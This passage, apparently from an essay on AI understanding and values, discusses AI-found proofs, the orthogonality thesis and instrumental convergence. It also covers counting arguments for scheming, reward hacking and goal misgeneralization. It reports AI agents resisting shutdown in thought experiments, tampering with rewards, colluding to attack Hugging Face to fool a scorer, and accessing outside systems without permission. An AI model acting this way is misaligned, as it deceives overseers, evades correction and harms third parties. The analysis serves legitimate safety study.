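The study was small, and there was no comparison group of grandmasters who practised on ordinary positions. Some of the improvement may have come from learning to expect strange moves. The researchers also couldn't have found a concept that no human can learn, because they were looking for teachable ones. Still, the experiment shows that a concept can be new to the best players in the world and yet learnable with a little study. The grandmasters learned the concepts without names or definitions, much as people learn to recognise a face.

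### A counterexample and a proof

In mathematics, people can study an AI's finished result directly. On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced on social media that he had a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture (Monash Lens, *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*). Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed it with a proof checker in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They record that Alpöge credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and the AI model Claude Fable with work that led to the answer.

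The conjecture is about rules that turn a set of numbers into an equally large set of new ones by adding and multiplying. Suppose a rule of this kind always gives different outputs for different inputs that are close enough together. The conjecture says that it must then give different outputs for inputs that are far apart too, so anyone who knows the output can work out the input. The counterexample turns *x*, *y* and *z* into these three numbers:

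(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who can work with fractions can check this. For example, for (1, −3/2, 13/2), the last formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Another short calculation shows that the rule keeps nearby inputs apart, so the conjecture is false.

Checking the example doesn't explain why it works. Terence Tao set out to explain it in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), dated one day after the announcement. He wrote that the formulas at first look like "a massive miracle". For the rule to work, 1,299 coefficients have to cancel to zero, but a polynomial of this size has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

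Tao's explanation starts with school algebra. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) is the product of a linear and a quadratic factor in three different ways:

- (t − 1) × (t² − 5t + 6)
- (t − 2) × (t² − 4t + 3)
- (t − 3) × (t² − 3t + 2)

Multiplication therefore sends three different pairs to the same cubic. But if we change the first pair slightly, we can still identify its linear factor from the new cubic, because that factor's root stays close to 1. Once we fix how the two factors share any constant multiplier, multiplication gives nearby pairs different cubics but can give distant pairs the same one, as a counterexample requires. Tao then restricts the multiplication rule so that it takes three numbers and gives three. He can prove that one restriction works, but he doesn't have a completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why.

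Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, took a different approach to the formulas, using simple properties to explain which terms appear but leaving the coefficients unexplained. So people had verified the counterexample almost immediately and understood most of it very quickly.

The **Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture** was harder to check because settling it took a full proof. It concerns how much advantage a quantum computer can have over an ordinary one on yes-or-no questions about long random strings of bits. If a quantum computer looks at the string *T* times, a polynomial of degree at most 2*T* gives the probability that it answers "yes". The conjecture is that if this probability varies substantially between strings, at least one bit must have a noticeable influence on it. An ordinary computer can then read that bit, look for another influential one and continue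 until the remaining bits hardly matter. For most random strings, it will find the likely answer without reading vastly more bits than the quantum computer.

On 6 November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence announced *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture*, which its research system had found using an unreleased Anthropic model. Two days later, Scott Aaronson, who had posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis in 2009, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he did not yet understand the proof. He trusted it because Lean had certified it and other experts had read and understood it. Four researchers at MIT and Stanford had already written an exposition. Aaronson thought people would very likely have found a proof themselves within some more years.

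People can understand both results, and there is reason to expect this to be common, because finding an argument can be far harder than following it. In *Sensitivity Conjecture resolved*, Aaronson estimated that finding the mathematician Hao Huang's short proof, which solved another old problem, had been hundreds of thousands or even millions of times harder than completely grasping it. With a gap that large, an AI could be much better than people at discovery and still produce ideas they can learn.

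### When results arrive faster than understanding

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a "tool and proxy" for understanding. People usually needed a new insight to solve a famous problem, and other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying that insight until students could learn it from a textbook. The medallists warned that AI companies often rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to identify the new ideas or credit earlier work. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, reported that the declaration came a week after AI had solved one of the field's biggest problems.

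Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), published on the website Proofs and Prompts. He pointed out that some human proofs already exceed what any one mathematician can absorb, such as the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which fills thousands of pages. Mathematicians also rely on theorems they have never fully understood. In the other response, M. Levent Doğan agreed that understanding matters more than results, but noted that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for producing papers.

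Nguyen is right that mathematicians can use a result before they understand it. But when they use a theorem that a person proved, they can usually find somebody who understands at least part of the proof. If results keep arriving faster than people can study them, there may be nobody who understands their proofs.

Following AI proofs was already a strain by late November. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a dinner at which Aaronson and his colleagues were trying to absorb AI proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis already felt like old news. Before dessert, they learned that OpenAI had also found the exact exponent of matrix multiplication.

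Results that people could understand individually can add up to something that nobody understands. To use invented numbers, suppose AI produces ten important proofs a week, and five teams of experts each need two weeks to understand one. Together the teams understand two and a half proofs a week, so the backlog grows by seven and a half a week and reaches 390 after a year. Any team could understand any one of those proofs, but if next year's work builds on all 390, nobody will understand its foundations.

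### Beyond understanding, or just too late?

The philosophers were mostly arguing about what humans can't understand even in principle, but people could understand the backlog if they had enough time. The lack of time matters more for safety because, as Wiener warned, people can't prevent an action if they understand it only after it happens.

Suppose an AI that runs a country's power grid detects a cyberattack and proposes to rewrite the control software within 20 minutes. Its engineers could understand the new code, but they would need three weeks, so that ability would help them little in deciding whether to allow the rewrite.

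A thought that nobody could ever understand might be less dangerous if people could test its results, as brewers did long before anyone knew about yeast. Doctors could try a vaccine based on a biological concept that no human could grasp, and stop if volunteers became ill. Testing works less well when the first failure is a disaster or when the AI can tell that it is being tested. A proof checker can establish that a theorem is true even if nobody understands the proof, but there is no comparable checker for whether a plan is good for people. Judging a plan is harder still if its goals rest on concepts that change as the AI learns.

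Why people can't follow an AI's thinking also affects what they can do about it. If they only lack time, they can slow the AI down, hire more experts or have it explain its ideas in smaller steps. If they could never follow some thoughts, more time won't help, and they would have to limit how far an AI may act on reasons they can't assess. There is still no clear example of such a thought, but there are already many results that people haven't had time to understand.

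## Does greater intelligence bring better values?

When an AI acts for reasons that people have no time to follow, people have to rely on its goals being good. Many hope that intelligence itself will produce good goals. They expect a mind far better than ours at mathematics to be better at ethics too, and to see at once that a world full of paper clips is not worth having.

Human examples give little support to the hope that greater intelligence brings better values. Armstrong notes in *General Purpose Intelligence* that some great scientists have been humane, like Darwin, some vindictive, like Newton, and a few monstrous, like Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological warfare experiments on prisoners. These few cases show that a brilliant person can have terrible aims, but we can't infer from them how a superintelligence would behave.

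### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012) generalized this observation in *The Superintelligent Will*. His **orthogonality thesis** is that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with something else, the way most people want a train ticket. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, where a point's position on one axis doesn't restrict its position on the other.

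Bostrom thinks our intuitions mislead us because we have met only human minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had nearly identical brains, though they seem very different. A machine could lack everything they had in common and care only about counting the grains of sand on one island.

The thesis draws on the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. A woman who believes it is raining takes an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every truth, including truths about what is good, and still have no desire to act on them.

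The thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate people by themselves. A machine might have another desire strong enough to override those beliefs, or it might plan superbly without ever forming them. It might even work so differently from us that it has nothing we could call a belief or a desire. Bostrom also borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care what he will suffer on any future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning his life so that anything painful happens on a Tuesday.

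Armstrong concedes that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally. A machine whose main goal is to be stupid would not stay intelligent, and a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any agent. He therefore defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any final goal, as long as the goal is manageable and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. Anyone who denies this has to name a goal that no capable agent could ever have. They also have to claim that no form of training or evolution could produce an agent with that goal, and that even a rich society with a million years and every reason to build one would fail.

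### A chess program that tries to lose

Some programs have orthogonality built in. A traditional chess program scores positions with a formula and looks ahead, as Samuel's checkers program did. Suppose it has three possible moves, and the opponent has two replies to each. Positive scores are good for the program.

| | Score after first reply | Score after second reply | Lowest score | Highest score |
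|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Move A** | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| **Move B** | −4 | 5 | −4 | 5 |
| **Move C** | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

The program assumes that its opponent will choose the reply that is worst for it, so it compares each move's lowest score and plays A. If we reverse the sign of every score, including those for winning and losing, a 3 counts as −3, and the worst reply for the program is the one with the highest original score. It therefore compares each move's highest original score and plays C, which guarantees a position no better than even. It avoids B, even though B could lead to the position with the lowest original score, because an opponent who also wanted to lose would never allow that.

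If a programmer flips the sign of a chess program's scoring function but leaves its search unchanged, the program will try to lose. Losing on purpose takes as much skill as winning, so a program that can look further ahead will find cleverer ways to give away its queen. More intelligence makes the program better at pursuing whichever goal the sign sets, but no amount of searching will change the sign.

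The example is less convincing for systems that learn their skills and goals together. AlphaZero's network estimates who will win and suggests which moves to examine, and training shaped both for winning. If someone reversed only the estimates, the network would still suggest good moves, so AlphaZero would probably play incoherently rather than lose expertly. The example fits language models even less well, because they have no single number to reverse.

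Belrose and Pope (2024) argue in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that training is unlikely to produce a network with a separate component for its goal. A system that could serve any goal equally well would have to keep a great deal of knowledge that its actual goal never requires. Training a whole network for its task also usually works better than assembling it from interchangeable parts.

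But entangled goals can still change. AlphaZero's training method could presumably produce a system that is superb at losing if it rewarded losing from the start. And when Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, the resulting model suggested that a user hire a hitman, yet it still understood what was wrong in the user's marriage. For learned systems, the thesis is therefore better understood as a claim about what training could produce than about whether someone could swap the goals of a finished system.

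### Why different goals lead to similar plans

Bostrom argues that some of a superintelligence's behaviour is predictable even if it could want almost anything, because certain things are useful for almost any goal. He calls this **instrumental convergence**. An AI trying to cure malaria, one trying to win at chess and one trying to calculate digits of pi would all do better with more computers, money and influence over people who might get in the way.

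Both machines would also do better at their tasks if nobody switched them off, whether or not they feared death or enjoyed power. Suppose the pi machine could run for ten years, but its operators plan to stop it after one. If it can prevent them, it will produce about ten times as many digits. The malaria researcher might gain as much from the same extra time.

For similar reasons, an agent will usually resist changes to its final goal, since a machine that aims to calculate digits of pi will calculate fewer of them if its goal changes. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) describes an imagined exception, in which a stronger AI captures a paper clip maximiser and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. The captor will destroy the maximiser and every paper clip it can find if the maximiser refuses, but will maintain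 a heap of paper clips the size of a Swedish mountain if it agrees. The maximiser agrees, because giving up its goal leads to more paper clips.

Even a modest goal can lead to endless demands. An AI that wants exactly 32 paper clips could make them in a minute and then acquire more and more equipment to check that there really are 32. It would do this only if it gave up nothing it cared about to make the extra checks, and Bostrom attaches similar conditions to his other examples. An agent may have no use for more intelligence of its own if it has reliable advisers, and Bostrom notes that the sea squirt digests part of its own brain once it has settled on a rock and no longer needs to swim. An agent with equally powerful rivals may gain little by trying to grab resources.

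Bruiger (2021) objects in *The Value Alignment Problem* that living things try to survive because survival is their ultimate goal, but a machine with a task won't protect itself unless someone also tells it to let nothing obstruct the task. He is right about Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, because it considered only chess moves. But an AI that can send emails, rent computers and copy its own files has more options. If it chooses among them by predicting which will best achieve its goal, it already has a reason to protect itself, without the extra instruction. Instrumental convergence therefore depends on how a system chooses its actions as well as on how intelligent it is.

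It also makes good behaviour hard to interpret. An AI that cooperates with people because it needs their electricity may behave just like one that cares about them, until it can generate its own.

### Would a superior mind discover morality?

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, an AI that reasons better than humans might discover moral truths, just as AI systems have already discovered mathematical ones. Immanuel Kant went further and held that greater rationality brings both a better understanding of what is right and a stronger motive to do it.

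Alan Gewirth tried to show in *Reason and Morality* (1978) that acting for a purpose is enough to commit an agent to morality. He argued that anyone who acts needs some freedom and well-being, and so must claim a right to them. Since the only ground for that claim is being an agent, anyone who makes it must, to be consistent, grant the same right to every other agent. Armstrong reports that the computer scientist András Kornai has applied this argument to AI.

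The doubtful step in Gewirth's argument is the one from needing something to claiming a right to it. A paper clip machine needs electricity, but it can try to get it without believing that anyone owes it any. Even if the argument did show that the machine was contradicting itself, the contradiction might matter to the machine only if it reduced its output.

According to Häggström, moral truth would restrain a superintelligence only if an objective morality exists, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and discovering it compels the agent to obey it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If the first condition has an even chance of holding, and each of the others has an even chance given the ones before it, the chance that all three hold is one in eight.

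Even a superintelligence that obeyed the true morality might not spare us. Suppose that morality requires creating as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are an inefficient way to do this, so the superintelligence would replace us with something that feels more pleasure per kilogram. In a passage that Häggström quotes, Bostrom considers a compromise in which humans keep the Milky Way and the other hundred billion galaxies are used to maximize pleasure.

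The realists' hope is weakest on the third condition. A historian can know exactly what honour demanded of a samurai without feeling any urge to obey. A realist may answer that samurai honour was only a custom, and that nobody can truly understand why torture is wrong without being moved to avoid it. But this makes being moved part of what "understanding" means. A machine that lacked understanding in this sense could still predict what a decent person would say about any case of torture. It could write a prizewinning essay on ethics and still pursue an unrelated goal, such as making paper clips. So even if moral knowledge always motivates, a superintelligence can do most of what worries us without it.

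### Two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, also challenge the usual argument that superintelligent AI is dangerous. Its two premises are that such an AI could escape human control and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept both but think "intelligence" means something different in each. To escape human control, they argue, an AI would need a greater degree of the general intelligence humans have, which includes the ability to reflect on goals. The second premise, known as the orthogonality thesis, is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find the best way to reach a given goal.

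Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, while the general has to keep asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A Go program that dominates the world would have to think like the general, looking beyond the board and realising that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent. They ask why such a program would never realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. They argue that people reflect on their goals and change them, so a greater intelligence should be able to do so too.

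Häggström agrees that an AI could question its goal, but asks what standard it would use. Suppose a paper clip maximiser considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. Until it changes its goal, it judges every option by how many paper clips it would produce, and protecting ecosystems scores badly. It can understand that killing everyone would cause suffering and still not count that as a reason against doing it.

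Müller and Cannon anticipate the objection that an AI might have moral insight without moral motivation. They ask whether this is possible, and whether a superintelligence with no motivation would be dangerous. But an agent can lack moral motives and still have many others. A hired killer, for example, may have no conscience but still want to be paid.

Their objection is stronger against the AI that people actually build. Häggström's maximiser has one clear goal, which makes its reflection predictable. He thinks humans change their goals partly because they don't clearly know what those goals are, and he admits that his argument assumes stable final goals are possible. A language model may be more like humans in this respect. If training leaves it with half-formed and conflicting aims, reflection could change them a great deal. But the result would depend on the aims it started with. A model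 with a weak aim of being honest and a strong aim of scoring well could resolve the conflict by dropping honesty.

Häggström credits Armstrong with a useful picture in which an AI's goals may settle in one of several places as it reflects. The orthogonality thesis suggests there are very many such places, while the Tall Order suggests there is only one. There could also be a moderate number, in which case the task would be to start the AI close enough to a good one.

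### Can a single-minded machine be flexible?

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that knowledge and values evolved together in living things, and he rejects the idea of an intelligence that serves one fixed goal. For example, the dislike of a berry's bitter taste is also a prediction that the berry will make you ill. An animal relies on its values to decide what to notice, and without them irrelevant facts would overwhelm it.

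Heylighen thinks a machine would also be overwhelmed by the number of possibilities. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a chess game can go in about 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways, more than any computer could examine. The real world offers far more possibilities. Researchers call the difficulty of deciding what is relevant the **frame problem**. A paper clip maximiser that tried to remove every obstacle would have to consider termites, rust, sunspots and nesting birds. If it replaced wood with metal to avoid termites, it would have more rust to deal with.

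Language models avoid this problem because they have learned from human text which next steps are plausible. Heylighen argues that they also absorb human values from that text. A model designing a paper clip factory won't suggest using people as raw material, because nothing it has learned makes that a sensible next step. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models and that the usual argument for instrumental convergence fails.

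His chess example weakens his argument. AlphaZero has one rigid goal, and it can't examine 10⁸⁸ games either. It plays better than any human because training toward that goal taught it which moves are worth examining. An agent does need some way of ignoring irrelevant facts, but that filter can serve a single goal. An agent can also be dangerous without removing every obstacle to its goal, since it can ignore the very unlikely ones.

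Heylighen could reply that chess is a closed game, and that a machine couldn't learn what matters in the open world from any single purpose. He may be right that human values are the most practical source of that knowledge. But a burglar also has to know what a family treasures to decide what to steal. In the same way, a model can use knowledge of human values to decide what is relevant without acting on those values.

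The evidence on current models is mixed. They usually give decent answers, as Heylighen predicts, but their training text includes many villains, and Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices when its task was to maximise profits. Heylighen also warns that pressure to maximise one measure encourages a system to exploit loopholes. His paper gives good reasons to doubt that anyone will accidentally build a pure paper clip maximiser. It doesn't show that a flexible mind must have good values, since people have flexible minds and some of them have bad values.

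### Counting the possible goals

The **counting argument** holds that if intelligence doesn't determine an AI's goals, those goals will probably be bad, because there are vastly more possible goals than goals that are good for people. Carlsmith has applied a version of it to scheming, in which an AI hides its real goals and behaves well in training so that it can pursue them later. Only a narrow range of goals would make an AI sincerely do what its trainers want, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal and still behave perfectly until training ends.

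Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn to add. There are 100 million ways to pair two numbers below 10,000. In an experiment they describe, researchers trained a network on 992 of these sums. The number of possible rules that get all 992 right has more than 430 million digits, and nearly all of those rules give nonsense for the other sums. But the network learned to add. Other researchers have deliberately produced networks that do well on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones, so bad solutions exist, but ordinary training tends not to find them.

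According to Belrose and Pope, the mistake is to treat every possibility as equally likely. They mention the cube factory puzzle. In one version, a factory makes cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. How likely is a cube to have an edge of 1 cm or less? If all lengths are equally likely, the answer is one half. If all volumes from 0 to 8 cubic centimetres are equally likely, it is one eighth. We can't choose between these answers without knowing how the factory works. Similarly, we can't work out which goals an AI is likely to have by counting the possible ones, unless we know something about how training works.

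Defenders of the counting argument have several replies. Carlsmith relies most on a looser version, which doesn't assume that all goals are equally likely. He argues that we don't know which goals training favours and that many possible goals could lead to scheming, so we should take scheming seriously until someone shows that training avoids it.

In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, some readers suggest repairing the counting argument by giving more weight to simpler rules, because more settings of a network's numbers produce them. This weighting correctly predicts that networks learn to add, and it could still favour a simple wrong goal over a complicated right one. But the argument then depends less on counting than on what is simple for a network, and "be helpful" may be fairly simple for a model that already has the concept.

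A comment on the same essay argues that sums and goals differ in a more important way. A network that has only memorised its examples will soon get a new sum wrong, and its trainers will notice, but a schemer that understands its situation will give the right answer in every test, whatever its goals. Passing tests therefore can't rule out scheming. This argument assumes that the AI already has long-term goals and can deceive people competently, which was not true of early networks. Still, it means that Belrose and Pope's evidence about addition can't support their estimate that the chance of scheming arising by itself is perhaps 0.1% or less.

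In May 2026, a reader commenting on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* argued that friendly goals will be rare however we count. The author replied with an analogy to evolution. Hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce a creature as clever as a mouse would give it legs, but clever animals often have legs because evolution favours them. The author agreed that counting provides some evidence, but thought it should carry less weight the further it is from how training works.

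Natural selection favours legs that work because they are useful to the animal that has them. Training may favour caring about people just as reliably if caring is the easiest way for an AI to behave well. But trainers can reward only the behaviour they observe, so if pretending to care is just as easy, the comparison with legs gives much less reason to expect that training will produce an AI that cares.

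### From possible to likely

*A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes writers for defending the modest claim that a hostile superintelligence is possible and then arguing as if they had shown it to be likely. Bostrom says in a footnote to his paper that the orthogonality thesis is about what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal might be hard. Armstrong adds that real developers will aim at a small part of the range of possible goals. He says the thesis is mainly a warning to them not to rely on intelligence to supply good values.

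The warning is sound, because none of the objections shows that a highly intelligent agent must care about people. Even one possible exception makes relying on intelligence to prevent cruelty a poor safety plan. But we can't infer from the warning how often training will go wrong. In 2012 Bostrom thought it would probably be easier to build a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi than one with human values. Pretraining has made that doubtful, because developers now start with a model full of human concepts and would struggle to make it care about nothing but pi.

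Much of the public disagreement is about likelihood too. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about AI. On the risk of human extinction, optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect, rather than in their values. The computer scientists Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Someone who accepts the orthogonality thesis could side with either of them.

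## Do learned systems form goals their makers did not choose?

Developers choose an objective for a language model, and training strengthens whatever satisfies it. They can't write a goal into the model directly, as Samuel wrote the value of a piece into his checkers program. There are three ways a system can end up with a goal that nobody chose. The developers may have misstated the objective, so that it rewards something they never wanted. The system may have learned to get a high score without doing the work that the score should measure. Or it may have learned another goal that fitted the training just as well as the intended one.

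### Bad objectives and gamed scores

The robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backward had a **misspecified objective**, because its programmer had penalised only knocks on the front bumper. Large companies make the same mistake. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models used more and more metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit partly to a "Nerdy" personality that users could choose. While training that personality, the company had unknowingly given especially high rewards for metaphors with creatures in them. No test score fell, so the problem became obvious only over several generations of models.

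An objective can also be sensible and still leave room for cheating. Anthropic describes **reward gaming**, also called reward hacking, as satisfying the letter of the training but not its spirit. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recalls a program from a decade ago that learned to collect the same few targets over and over in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race. A much newer agent was assigned to recreate a piece of software and found a way to get the original. It briefly considered whether this was allowed, concluded, "We just need solve. Fine," then handed in a copy and received a high reward.

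The boat could illustrate either problem, because points were a poor measure of racing. But a programmer who sees the boat going in circles can rewrite the scoring formula. Gaming is harder to eliminate, because a more capable system finds loopholes that the author of the check never thought of. OpenAI reports that its models' cheats have become more complex as the models have improved.

A system that often gains by cheating may come to pursue the score itself. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding many disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. The company discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier version, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

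Anthropic later left the loopholes in to test what such training does. It trained a large model on 80 real training environments (tasks with automatic checks) in which models had cheated or could have. The model strongly pursued high scores. In simulations it attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. It had not gone that far before this training. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, cite an earlier Anthropic result in which cheating on programming tasks led to emergent misalignment on unrelated ones. The misconduct that Anthropic describes in the 80-environment experiment was clearly a way to get a better score.

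### The coin at the end of the level

Training can also go wrong when the objective is right and the agent doesn't cheat. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* using CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the researchers always put the coin at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent became good at reaching it. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

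A small calculation shows why training could not prevent this. One hypothetical agent heads for the coin and another just heads right, and both are skilled enough never to die. They play 1,000 levels with the coin at the end, then another 1,000 in which the coin is somewhere else in 20. The agent that heads right bumps into the coin by accident in 11 of those 20.

| | Coin always at the end | Coin moved in 20 levels |
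|---|---|---|
| **Heads for the coin** | 10,000 points | 10,000 points |
| **Heads right** | 10,000 points | 9,910 points |

In the first set of levels the two agents score the same, so training produces whichever behaviour is easier to learn, and running right is easier than recognising a coin. In the second set the scores differ by less than 1%, but even that difference can steer training towards the coin. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent pursued the coin far more reliably when they placed it at random in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins scattered over only the last fifth of each level went after coins anywhere.

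Scores alone can hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the usual way still got the coin in 59% of levels after the researchers moved it, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The trained agent collected coins that lay in its path, and its small advantage may have come only from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues call this **goal misgeneralization**. The agent's abilities carry over to the new situation, but the goal its trainers intended does not. To separate this from ordinary blundering, they ask which of two explanations makes the agent's path more likely. Either it was pursuing some goal, or it was a mere device following a fixed routine. For the first explanation, they take every possible goal, multiply its probability beforehand by the chance that it would produce this path, and add up the results:

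P(path if it has a goal) = Σ P(goal) × P(path given that goal)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "get the coin" and "go right" are equally likely goals before the agent is observed. The agent then crosses ten pits, passes the coin and stops at the wall. An agent with the goal "go right" would do this half the time, one with the goal "get the coin" would do it 1% of the time, and a device pressing buttons by rote would do it once in a million attempts. Averaged over the two goals, the probability of this behavior is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.255. That is far more than one in a million, so the agent looks goal-directed. "Go right" contributes 0.25 of the 0.255, so it is about 98% likely to be the goal. The researchers could do the full calculation only in a tiny grid world, because real games have too many possible goals and paths.

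In another of their games, agents used keys to open chests and earned points only for the chests. Chests outnumbered keys two to one during training, so picking up every key always helped. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. The agents had learned to treat collecting keys as a goal in itself rather than just a means of opening chests.

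These agents may have had goals only in a loose sense. An agent that always runs right may have a habit rather than a plan. The CoinRun agent's parts had also learned different things, since the part that chose moves had learned to go right, while the part that predicted future points had learned to look for a particular place. The experiments don't show that a small network wants anything, but they do show that a system can keep all its skill and apply it to something its makers never asked for, even when they measured exactly what they wanted.

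### What evolution does and doesn't show

Langosco and colleagues compare their agents to human beings, who care more about food and love than about the descendants that natural selection rewarded. The comparison suggests why a learner might adopt a substitute goal. Descendants arrive slowly and are hard to plan for, whereas an animal finds out within minutes whether it has found a meal. A creature with a short life and a small brain may even leave more descendants by pursuing food than by trying to work out how to maximise them. The substitute goal causes trouble only when circumstances change. For example, a taste for sugar was useful when people got most of their sugar from ripe fruit, but it is harmful now that they shop in supermarkets.

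Carlsmith points out the main weakness of the analogy, which is that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness to aim at, while a language model already has a concept of honesty. The CoinRun agent was in the same position as early humans, because it had to learn everything from the picture on the screen and the points, and nobody could tell it in words that the goal was to get the coin. Both examples are therefore weaker evidence about language models than they first appear.

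However, a language model also has the concept of a grader. Training that rewards answers a grader accepts could teach the model either to do the job well or to get the grader's approval, and both goals earn the same reward whenever the grader is right. Unlike evolution, developers can notice the difference and add training examples in which the two goals conflict. In CoinRun, this meant moving a coin. With a real grader, developers would have to find the cases it marks wrongly, and if they knew all of those, they would already have corrected the grader.

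### Seven hundred agents and an imaginary examiner

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents through a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to retrieve a secret piece of data, the "flag", by exploiting a particular weakness in a program. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents discovered a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI, the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

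Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag without doing the exercise. But they had read a research paper about the test and believed that a scorer would check their records and fail anyone who had found the flag the wrong way. They spent the next few days trying to deceive this scorer and hoped to find clues about it at Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have handed in their flags and received full marks without attacking anyone.

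METR had AI systems analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| **Information about the scorer, or access to it** | 97 |
| **A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts** | 89 |
| **Shared infrastructure or login details** | 66 |
| **Exploring whatever turned up** | 44 |
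| **An assignment from another agent** | 25 |
| **Helping other agents** | 21 |

METR had no time to check these labels closely, and the labels depend on what the agents wrote in their chains of thought. But OpenAI does not grade the chains of thought, which gives the agents less reason to disguise their motives there. The agents' actions are also consistent with the pattern.

Many of the agents recognised that they were doing something wrong. One wrote that breaking into outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. METR found only three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none that told one.

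The incident partly resembles CoinRun. The agents already had what would have earned them the points, but they pursued a grader's approval instead, which had probably gone along with points in training. An agent that simply maximised its score would have had to know how the scoring worked. These agents acted on a guess about it, and by OpenAI's account their efforts did nothing to improve their results.

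### Claude and the real internet

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems without permission. These models were also taking hacking tests. They were told they had no internet connection, but someone had set up the tests wrongly, so they did have one. In July, Anthropic had first explained that Claude apparently thought its targets were part of the simulation. In the September assessment, Anthropic regretted relying so heavily on what Claude said it believed, and identified two faults in the models themselves.

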